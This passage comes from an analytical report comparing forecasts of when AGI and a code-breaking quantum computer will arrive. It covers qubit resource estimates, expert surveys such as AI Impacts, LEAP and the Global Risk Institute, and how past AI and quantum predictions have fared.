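| Webster and colleagues | 2048-bit RSA | Longer connections, 1-millisecond cycle | 9.5 million | Within a month |
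| Cain and colleagues | 2048-bit RSA | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle | 11,961 | 264 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle | 26,000 | 10 days |

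All the estimates in the table assume a physical error rate of about 0.1%. Of the RSA estimates, only the one from 2019 meets the 24-hour limit. Webster and colleagues estimate that Pinnacle could also factor a 2048-bit number within a day, with 381,000 qubits. If the same limit is applied to the elliptic-curve attack, only Google's estimate meets it.

### How long the gap would take to close

A simple way to turn a resource estimate into a date is to count how many times the largest machine must double in size. If qubit numbers double every h years and the requirement halves every r years, then

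years to wait = log₂(qubits needed / qubits today) / (1/h + 1/r)

Suppose today's largest machine has 1,100 physical qubits and an attack needs 500,000. The gap is 8.8 doublings. If the requirement stays the same, closing the gap takes about 9 years with a doubling every year, or 22 years with a doubling every two and a half years. If the requirement also halves every 4 years, the 9 years fall to about 7. If it halves only every 20 years, the 22 years fall to about 20. Counting from late 2026, the four resulting dates range from late 2033 to late 2048.

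The starting size and the rates are only assumptions. The requirement recently fell from 20 million qubits to one million in six years, halving every 1.4 years, which is much faster than the calculation assumes. If that continued and hardware doubled in size every year, the wait would be about five years. But the requirement can't fall indefinitely. Webster and colleagues note a suggestion that another tenfold reduction is implausible with the surface code, so further large savings would probably depend on connections between qubits that are harder to build.

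Today's qubit count is also a poor starting point, because it includes qubits that are not good enough for error correction. Starting from Willow's 105 qubits instead widens the gap to 12.2 doublings and adds more than three years at the faster hardware rate and more than eight at the slower one. This estimate still assumes that error rates will improve to 0.1% and stay there as chips grow, and that control systems and decoders will keep up.

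The estimate is very different for neutral atoms. Cain and colleagues' design uses 11,961 atoms. That is 4.6 doublings from the 500 atoms that have taken part in fault-tolerant processing, or about 5 to 11 years at the same two rates. It is only one doubling from the 6,100 atoms that experimenters have trapped, but this comparison is less useful because trapping an atom is much easier than computing with it. Comparing 6,100 atoms with Google's 500,000 qubits would be a mistake, since that estimate is for a machine with a much faster cycle.

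### Dates from company roadmaps

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool, built by researchers at MIT, that makes a similar comparison using companies' roadmaps. The calculator extrapolates the number of physical qubits in a company's roadmap and divides by the number needed for each logical qubit. It then finds the year in which the machine could solve a given problem faster than an ordinary computer of the same price. For factoring a 2048-bit number, that year is 2034 with IBM's roadmap, 2033 with IonQ's and 2028 with QuEra's.

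Mejia and colleagues consider the roadmaps too optimistic, especially QuEra's. They mention that Google researchers have suggested the mid-2030s and that, according to a 2020 study, success was unlikely before 2039. The dates from IBM's and IonQ's roadmaps are near the early end of the doubling calculation's range, and QuEra's is about five years earlier than any of the calculation's four results.

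Some of the optimism comes from the calculator's settings. It starts with 32 physical qubits per logical qubit for IonQ and improves that ratio by 23% a year, to about six or fewer by 2033. Cain and colleagues' most compact design for RSA needs about eight for the whole machine and would take decades to factor one number. Such a machine would still count as a success in the calculator, because an ordinary computer would take far longer.

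## What experts expect and why they disagree

Forecasters who use trend lines and resource estimates still have to make judgements, such as how long the current rate of progress will last, or how soon engineers will fix a fault that nobody has seen yet. Surveys collect these judgements from people who know the field. The median dates for AGI range from 2028 to 2098, depending on the forecasters and the question. In the main quantum survey, several experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years below 5%, and one puts it above 99%.

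### Two answers from the same AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of AI Impacts' fourth survey. In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, Portfolio reports. The table gives the dates by which respondents saw an even chance of reaching each of AI Impacts' two milestones.

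| Round | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date for all tasks hardly moved in the first six years. It then came 12 years closer in one year, probably because ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, and five years closer the following year.

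The gap between the two columns has never been less than 56 years, so it isn't an accident of one sample. A change of wording can move the date by much more than the eight years between AI Impacts' 2042 and LEAP's 2050, so that difference means very little.

Answers to the two questions are closer together for the early years, which often matter more to a planner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance that it could do all occupations by 2037. That gap is only ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. The 10% date for occupations has also barely changed since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, whose respondents put it at 2036, 20 years after the survey.

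### LEAP, Metaculus and a poll from October

The LEAP panel answered its latest published AGI questions in April and May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about a far more precisely defined milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on METR's software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' median dates for this milestone and for AGI are therefore two decades apart.

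Some LEAP questions ask experts to forecast the panel's future opinion rather than the events themselves. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario and reworded it after criticism. A predicted share of panelists can differ greatly from a probability. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

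On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it between 2029 and 2031. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views.

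### How one set of quantum answers gives two averages

Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector, has published an annual survey by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani. The main question each year is how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Respondents choose one of seven answers, which cover probability ranges of different widths. "Extremely unlikely" means less than 1%, while "about 50%" means 30% to 70%.

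To average the answers, Mosca and Piani turn each one into a number, using the top of its range for one average and the bottom for another. The table shows these values, from their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, and the ten-year answers from the last two surveys.

| Answer | High value | Low value | Experts in 2024 survey | Experts in 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 100% | 99% | 0 | 1 |
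| Very likely (over 95%) | 99% | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 95% | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| About 50% | 70% | 30% | 5 | 7 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 30% | 5% | 7 | 6 |
| Very or extremely unlikely (under 5%) | 5% or 1% | 1% or 0% | 15 | 7 |

With these values, the 26 answers in the 2025 survey average about 49% on the high count and 28% on the low one, the figures Mosca and Piani published in March 2026. The seven experts who chose "about 50%" account for half of the difference, because each counts as 70% in the high average and 30% in the low one.

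The range from 28% to 49% therefore reflects the width of the answer bands, not a margin of error, and it greatly understates how much the experts disagree. Seven of them put the ten-year chance below 5%, and six put it above 70%. They agree more about longer periods. The two averages rise to 51% and 70% for 15 years, and Mosca and Piani found that 92% of the panel put the chance within 20 years at about even or better.

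### What a small, changing panel does to the trend

A year earlier the ten-year averages were 19% and 34%. Some accounts give 14% for the lower one, but Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 results shows that 14% was the high average for five years. The high ten-year average rose by 15 percentage points in a year, which does not necessarily mean that experts had become much more optimistic.

Part of the rise comes from the later deadline. "Within ten years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 survey and by 2035 in the next, so the average should rise even if nobody changes their mind. In the 2024 survey, the high average rose from 34% at ten years to 62% at fifteen, or nearly six points for each extra year.

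The panel also shrank, from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025, so the averages could have risen without any expert changing a forecast. If the six most sceptical members in 2024 had dropped out and the rest had kept their views, the high average would have risen from 34% to 42%. Moving the ten-year period forward by a year would then have brought the high average to about 48% and the low average to about 28%, almost exactly the 2025 results.

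This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that the sceptics left. New members may also have joined. But it means we can't tell from the totals alone whether opinion moved. The panel is also so small that one person's trivial change of mind visibly affects the result. If someone who thinks the chance is about 30% switches from "unlikely" to "about 50%", the high average rises by 1.5 points.

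A better method is to follow the same people. Fourteen experts took part in every survey from 2019 to 2024, and their forecasts for any given calendar year stayed roughly the same, which suggests that they saw progress as steady. Respondents in the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those in the 2025 survey did. Mosca and Piani attribute the later dip to a change in expectations after the pandemic. Optimism probably still did rise somewhat in 2025, because respondents mentioned Google's Willow results and Gidney's estimate of fewer than a million qubits, both good reasons to expect a machine sooner.

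### Named positions on AGI

OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years (R&D World, 2026). By AGI he means an AI that can do almost any intellectual task involving a computer, though it would be better at some than at others. He was building on a remark by Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founder, that today's models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems". Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The two men describe today's models in much the same way but disagree about how long the weak spots will last. Brockman is optimistic because he has seen them disappear. One of his engineers could not get a model to do low-level systems programming, but a later version did it from a design document.

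Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on the feedback argument. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The AI Futures Project's short timelines rest on the same argument. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

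Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is less specific about the date. He said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The estimate is about danger, but it implies at least a 10% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by 2036. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he once expected such AI in decades or centuries and now thinks it "might be just in a few years".

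Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to this method, but a different one could still produce AGI soon.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes the most detailed case that AGI is far off. He argues that the gains seen from larger models and more data are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law ran out. He also says that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training, a weakness he first wrote about in 1998. In his view, the mind has parts that work in different ways, so a system built around one mechanism for predicting sequences won't match it. He favours hybrid designs and specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures.

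The first of these arguments has held up poorly. Marcus made it in October 2025, citing two disappointing models, Llama 4 and GPT-5, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since kept rising by about as much each year as before. His argument about unfamiliar problems has held up better. METR's results from November 2026, in which models did worst at tasks that call for judgement, are at least consistent with it. In September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

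### Named positions on quantum computing

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims for quantum computers, now urges organisations to replace their encryption. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, quotes him on the "clearest warning" he can offer in public, a comparison with 1939 and 1940, when researchers stopped publishing openly on nuclear fission. The comparison implies that people close to the hardware may know more than they publish, which outsiders cannot check.

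*Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Aaronson as saying that hardware experts now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029, but its headline calls that date "plausible". Expecting a machine by 2029 should mean giving it a better than 50% chance of arriving by then, whereas many people would call a 10% chance plausible. The Global Risk Institute's averages would fit easily with a 10% chance by 2029, but not with a 50% chance.

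In his 2025 paper on factoring, Craig Gidney supported phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030. He did not expect a large enough quantum computer by then, but he preferred not to let security depend on slow progress. Two of Google's security engineers, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, have set 2029 as their deadline. Both dates are choices about how much risk to accept, not forecasts, and somebody who thought the machine would most likely arrive in 2040 could sensibly choose either one.

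Gil Kalai, who expects correlated errors to prevent large quantum computers from working, would presumably give a low probability of building one within any period. But in the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, only one of the 32 experts put the chance of building one within 30 years below 5%, and 28 put it above 70%. One panel member went no higher than 50%, expecting that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either have built the machine or have found out what prevents it.

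Most of the panel's sceptics doubt how fast progress will be. One put the chance of breaking RSA within ten years at "near-zero", because the gap between today's machines and what is required is enormous, but added that progress might accelerate very suddenly at some point. Bill Coish of McGill University, a member of the 2025 panel, reviewed the obstacles for each type of hardware and concluded that they were mainly engineering problems. He thinks someone will probably break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

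### Who answers, and what they have to gain

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at academic venues, so it probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, which now publish less there. Researchers at these companies see new models first and often expect AGI soonest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's panel also forecasts much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Company staff are probably better informed, and people who already believed in short timelines are probably more likely to join an AI company. The surveys can't separate these two effects.

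The quantum panel has similar gaps. The security consultant Marin Ivezic notes in his commentary on Mosca and Piani's latest survey that none of the 26 respondents is based in China, although the panel sees China as the most likely challenger to North America. Few of them work for companies building fault-tolerant machines. Of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research, most thought it could change the timeline by two years or more. People who spend their careers trying to build quantum computers are also more likely than other physicists to believe it can be done.

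Many of these forecasters also have a financial interest in what they forecast. Brockman and Amodei run companies that raise money on the expectation of very capable AI, and Marcus describes the investment in AGI as "literally a trillion dollar bet". Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells products for replacing vulnerable encryption, as they disclose in their reports. The experts they survey give their own answers, but Mosca and Piani choose whom to invite and which figures to emphasise. Ivezic sells advice on the same subject and recommends his own readiness benchmark as a better guide than their survey.

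It is harder to say in which direction these interests bias forecasts. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said executives choose their public words "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, public statements from AI companies may understate how soon their leaders expect dangerous AI, even though investors reward optimism. A forecaster's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

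### Trends, base rates and old answers

Forecasters who see the same data can disagree about whether to extend the trend or start from a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly similar efforts have succeeded. Marcus relies partly on a base rate when he says that for 25 years AI researchers have promised to solve the remaining problems next year with a little more data.

LEAP's experts seem to expect progress to stay on trend for a few months and then slow sharply. When they answered, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Their median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies that the horizon would then double at most once every two and a half years or so. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert expected such an abrupt slowdown,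 but the panel as a whole did not expect the recent pace to last. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for relying on base rates, expected less of a slowdown than the experts.

Neither approach has much data to draw on for quantum computing. Logical error rates in large codes have been measured for only a few years. One member of the 2024 panel found the date very hard to estimate because so few engineering projects have overcome difficulties of this kind, which means there is no good base rate.

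Experts disagree partly because they answered at different times. AI Impacts' respondents gave their dates before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, the longest 50% time horizon of any model was at least 16 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the forecast date for all tasks kept moving five years earlier every year, a survey in December 2026 would give about 2032, but past changes have been far too irregular to rely on this.

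Even LEAP's forecasts were becoming outdated while the survey was still open. On 8 May, near the end of the survey period, METR published an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for Mythos Preview, almost the level that the panel expected for December.

The quantum survey is also out of date. The experts answered before they could read about the Pinnacle design or Google's estimate for elliptic curves, and well before the Helios results of October. Ivezic concludes that planners should track engineering measurements instead of opinions. That seems only partly right, because measurements are more current but a planner still needs someone's judgement to turn them into a date.

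### If everyone dated the same event

Some of the most striking disagreements about AGI would disappear if people used the same definition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says AGI has already arrived, while Marcus thinks it is nowhere near. But Huang was talking about an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. The two men agree that today's AI could not run a large company.

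The same is true of the four years between Metaculus's two dates, and probably of most of the 56 years between AI Impacts' two questions. The results of the Cybernews poll and LEAP would also be closer, but some of the 20-year difference might remain because the poll is newer and had different respondents.

Forecasters disagree even when the event is precisely defined. On LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks, the median dates ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public. Experts also disagreed with one another. Across all of LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If they mean variance, the spread of dates would still be about 70% as wide if all the experts came to agree, because the width depends on the square root of the variance.

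For quantum computing, a shared definition would change much less. It would separate the 2029 deadlines and product launches from forecasts of an attack, and it would distinguish RSA from elliptic curves, which the Global Risk Institute's survey doesn't ask about. But the survey's experts have been estimating when one precisely defined event will happen since 2019, and their answers for ten years ahead still cover almost the whole scale. They disagree about how quickly engineers can build much larger machines without losing accuracy, and probably will until somebody builds one.

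## How past forecasts have turned out

Planners who are unsure which experts to believe can check how their earlier forecasts turned out. In AI, most forecasters have recently expected too little progress, while several company leaders promised results by dates that have now passed. Far fewer quantum computing forecasts can be checked yet, because most have deadlines in the 2030s.

### Scoring a forecast

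To score a forecast, one needs a clear question with a deadline, a stated probability, and a resolution, meaning an agreed way to decide what happened. "AI will soon transform medicine" has none of these. The most common score is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

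Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey of 421 people. The median forecaster put the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the third rating had not risen, the average would have been 0.12. With only three questions, one outcome can make the same forecasts look good or bad.

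Other forecasts give a range, and a 90% range should contain the answer nine times out of ten. Carlini (2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*) asked readers for 90% ranges on questions such as how AI would rank in a major programming contest by 2027. The ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the answer. Readers were overconfident on every question, whether they expected fast or slow progress.

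### How far forecasters underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

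Todd is a member of the LEAP panel, so some of his forecasts are on record. He expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, to reach 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score reached 53% a year before that deadline. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 94% in September 2026.

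Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by fixed amounts, but at low scores steady progress tends to multiply the score. If a model has gone from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement later would probably take it from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

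The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Mathematicians may need years to validate the solution, but he already considers his forecast badly wrong.

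An older and larger test had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. On four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their Brier score on that question would be about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

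The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.6 million among experts. So the low AI forecasts don't come from a general tendency to underestimate new technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat the rule. However, the rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

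Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey after ChatGPT appeared and judged the experts' overall record "just right". The people in Epoch's survey also did fairly well on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
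| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it should, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on the benchmark in December 2024, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the news. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Knowing a recent measurement seems to have helped forecasters more than any insight into how AI develops.

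### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was unusually easy to grade because it made many dated, numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, compares how fast each quantity has moved with the scenario's forecast and puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The results behind that average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in one of the group's model runs, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

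The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the figure is averaged by category. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75% using the mean, or 84% using the median.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. By then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from its calculation, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and some predictions about computing power. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from the change in method, so we can't conclude that progress sped up by that much.

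The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the authors say this hasn't happened as far as they know. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

Even so, the scenario was one of the more accurate forecasts of its time, and it erred in the opposite direction from most. It described the pace its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. When they wrote it, their model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Eli Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

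### Promises that lapsed

Some company leaders' forecasts were wrong. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which Taylor grades as mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October, he said AI was writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic. The timing is within Todd's allowance of six to eighteen months, but the figure covers only the company Amodei runs. Taylor grades the forecast as false and objects that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure.

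AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent settled forecasts and counts four as misses. The misses include Musk's and Amodei's forecasts, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site uses AI models to check its verdicts. Taylor's much longer list also shows that predictions about 2025 were mostly too optimistic.

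These lists seem to contradict Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute largely because of how people collected the forecasts. Everyone on a panel answers the same question, whereas a list of notable statements, as Taylor points out, mostly includes people who expect something dramatic soon, because predictions of an ordinary year rarely make news.

An overoptimistic forecast can also miss by less than a cautious one. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but if OpenAI's proof holds, AI solved one about nine months after his deadline and 28 years before the researchers' median date.

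Sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus agreed a set of tasks with the researcher Miles Brundage, and correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. But he also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", although it anticipated the progress in mathematics.

### Test scores, revenue and jobs

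Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been both too high and too low, but revenue grew much faster than expected. The median forecaster in Epoch's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. For 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by December, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In September, Anthropic alone had an annualised revenue of about $65 billion, while AI 2027 had forecast $38 billion for the leading company.

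Effects on jobs have been much smaller. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. At the end of 2025, the share of work done with AI's help was still small, at 5.7%, but higher than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

In the best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and the country now has a shortage. Hinton was forecasting how well software would read scans, but hospitals also need people for the rest of the job. An employer who had cut training places on his advice would be short of staff now, even if he had been right about the software. Anyone who plans headcount from benchmark scores runs the same risk.

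### Quantum roadmaps and false alarms

In September 2020 IBM promised quantum chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023. It delivered all three on time. But the largest, the 1,121-qubit Condor, performed only about as well as the 433-qubit chip, and IBM turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. In 2022 it had also promised a system of more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, but the chips it announced in November 2025 had 120 and 112 qubits.

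Other companies missed simpler targets. Rigetti said in 2018 that it would deploy a 128-qubit chip within a year, but its largest chip at the end of 2024 had 84 qubits. Google hoped to show by the end of 2017 that a quantum computer could outperform an ordinary one at some task, but didn't claim success until October 2019.

IBM reliably delivered the qubit numbers it promised up to three years ahead, but a code-breaking machine needs accurate qubits as well as many of them. The companies' 2029 targets are for fault-tolerant machines, which nobody has delivered at that scale, so IBM's record of delivering chips on time is weak evidence about whether those targets will be met. QuEra's target of 100 logical qubits in 2026 is similarly hard to grade, because its experiment with 96 came close by count alone.

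Reports that a quantum computer has "broken RSA" have so far been false. In December 2022 a Chinese team factored a 48-bit number using 10 qubits and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to factor a 2048-bit number. Researchers at Google then implemented the method and found that it stopped working at about 80 bits, even if the quantum part worked perfectly. In 2024 news outlets reported a threat to "military-grade" encryption after researchers in Shanghai factored a 22-bit number on a D-Wave machine. A person can factor a number that small by hand, because there are at most 309 primes to try. Neither team produced the factors of a 2048-bit number, which anyone could have checked in seconds.

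Sceptics of quantum computing have rarely given dates. Gil Kalai, for example, predicts that correlated errors will stop large machines from working, but he sets no deadline. Jensen Huang said in January 2025 that 15 years would be early for a very useful quantum computer and 30 would be late. Nobody can confirm that forecast before 2040, and he became more optimistic within months.

Most of the forecasts in the Global Risk Institute's survey can't be checked yet. The five-year deadlines from its 2019 and 2020 rounds have passed without a publicly known code-breaking quantum computer. This result reveals little about who forecasts well, because an expert who gave a 1% chance gets a Brier score (squared error) of 0.0001, and one who gave 5% gets 0.0025.

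The survey's averages show how opinion changed. The high ten-year average was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*. It rose to 34% in 2024, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), and to 49% in 2025. The five-year average rose from 6% in 2022 to 11% in 2023 and 14% in 2024.

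The later deadline in each survey could account for all the increases up to 2024. In the 2024 survey, the high average rose by about four points for each extra year between the five-year and ten-year marks, so yearly rises of three to five points would appear even if nobody had changed their mind about the date. The larger jump in 2025 may be partly due to changes in the panel.

### Are today's dates too late?

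If forecasters have underestimated AI progress, their dates for AGI may also be too late. The median expert forecast in LEAP is 2050, a 24-year wait. If progress is really 1.5 times as fast as the experts assumed, the wait would fall to 16 years and the date to 2042. But if half of the wait is for abilities that benchmarks don't measure, and only the other half gets shorter, the date would be 2046. Past forecasts give a rough idea of the error in the measured part, but not of how large that part is.

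The many underestimates are also not independent. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and raised scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so a forecaster who missed that one change would have been wrong on a dozen benchmarks. Some forecasters, like Todd, have since corrected for it, so moving their dates earlier now would correct for the same error twice.

Underestimates can also be identified sooner than overestimates. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 proved too low in 2026, as soon as a model came close to it. If it had been too high, nobody could have known until 2030. His forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody can confirm that until the year ends. Counting errors before the deadlines pass will therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

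Accuracy over a year or two also does not show whose forecasts about 2040 to trust. In Epoch's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, but most AGI forecasts look much further ahead than 300 days.

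The record of past forecasts is most useful for short-range forecasts of things people already measure, such as next year's benchmark score or a company's revenue. For these, a forecaster can start from the recent trend, take the median of several people's forecasts, and make the range wider than feels natural. The record offers no similar adjustments for the date of AGI as LEAP defines it, or of a CRQC. A missed deadline can show that a particular forecast was wrong, but no method of dating either event has yet proved right, because neither has happened. Quantum computing forecasts have also erred in both directions, since companies have missed hardware targets while the estimated size of the machine needed has fallen.

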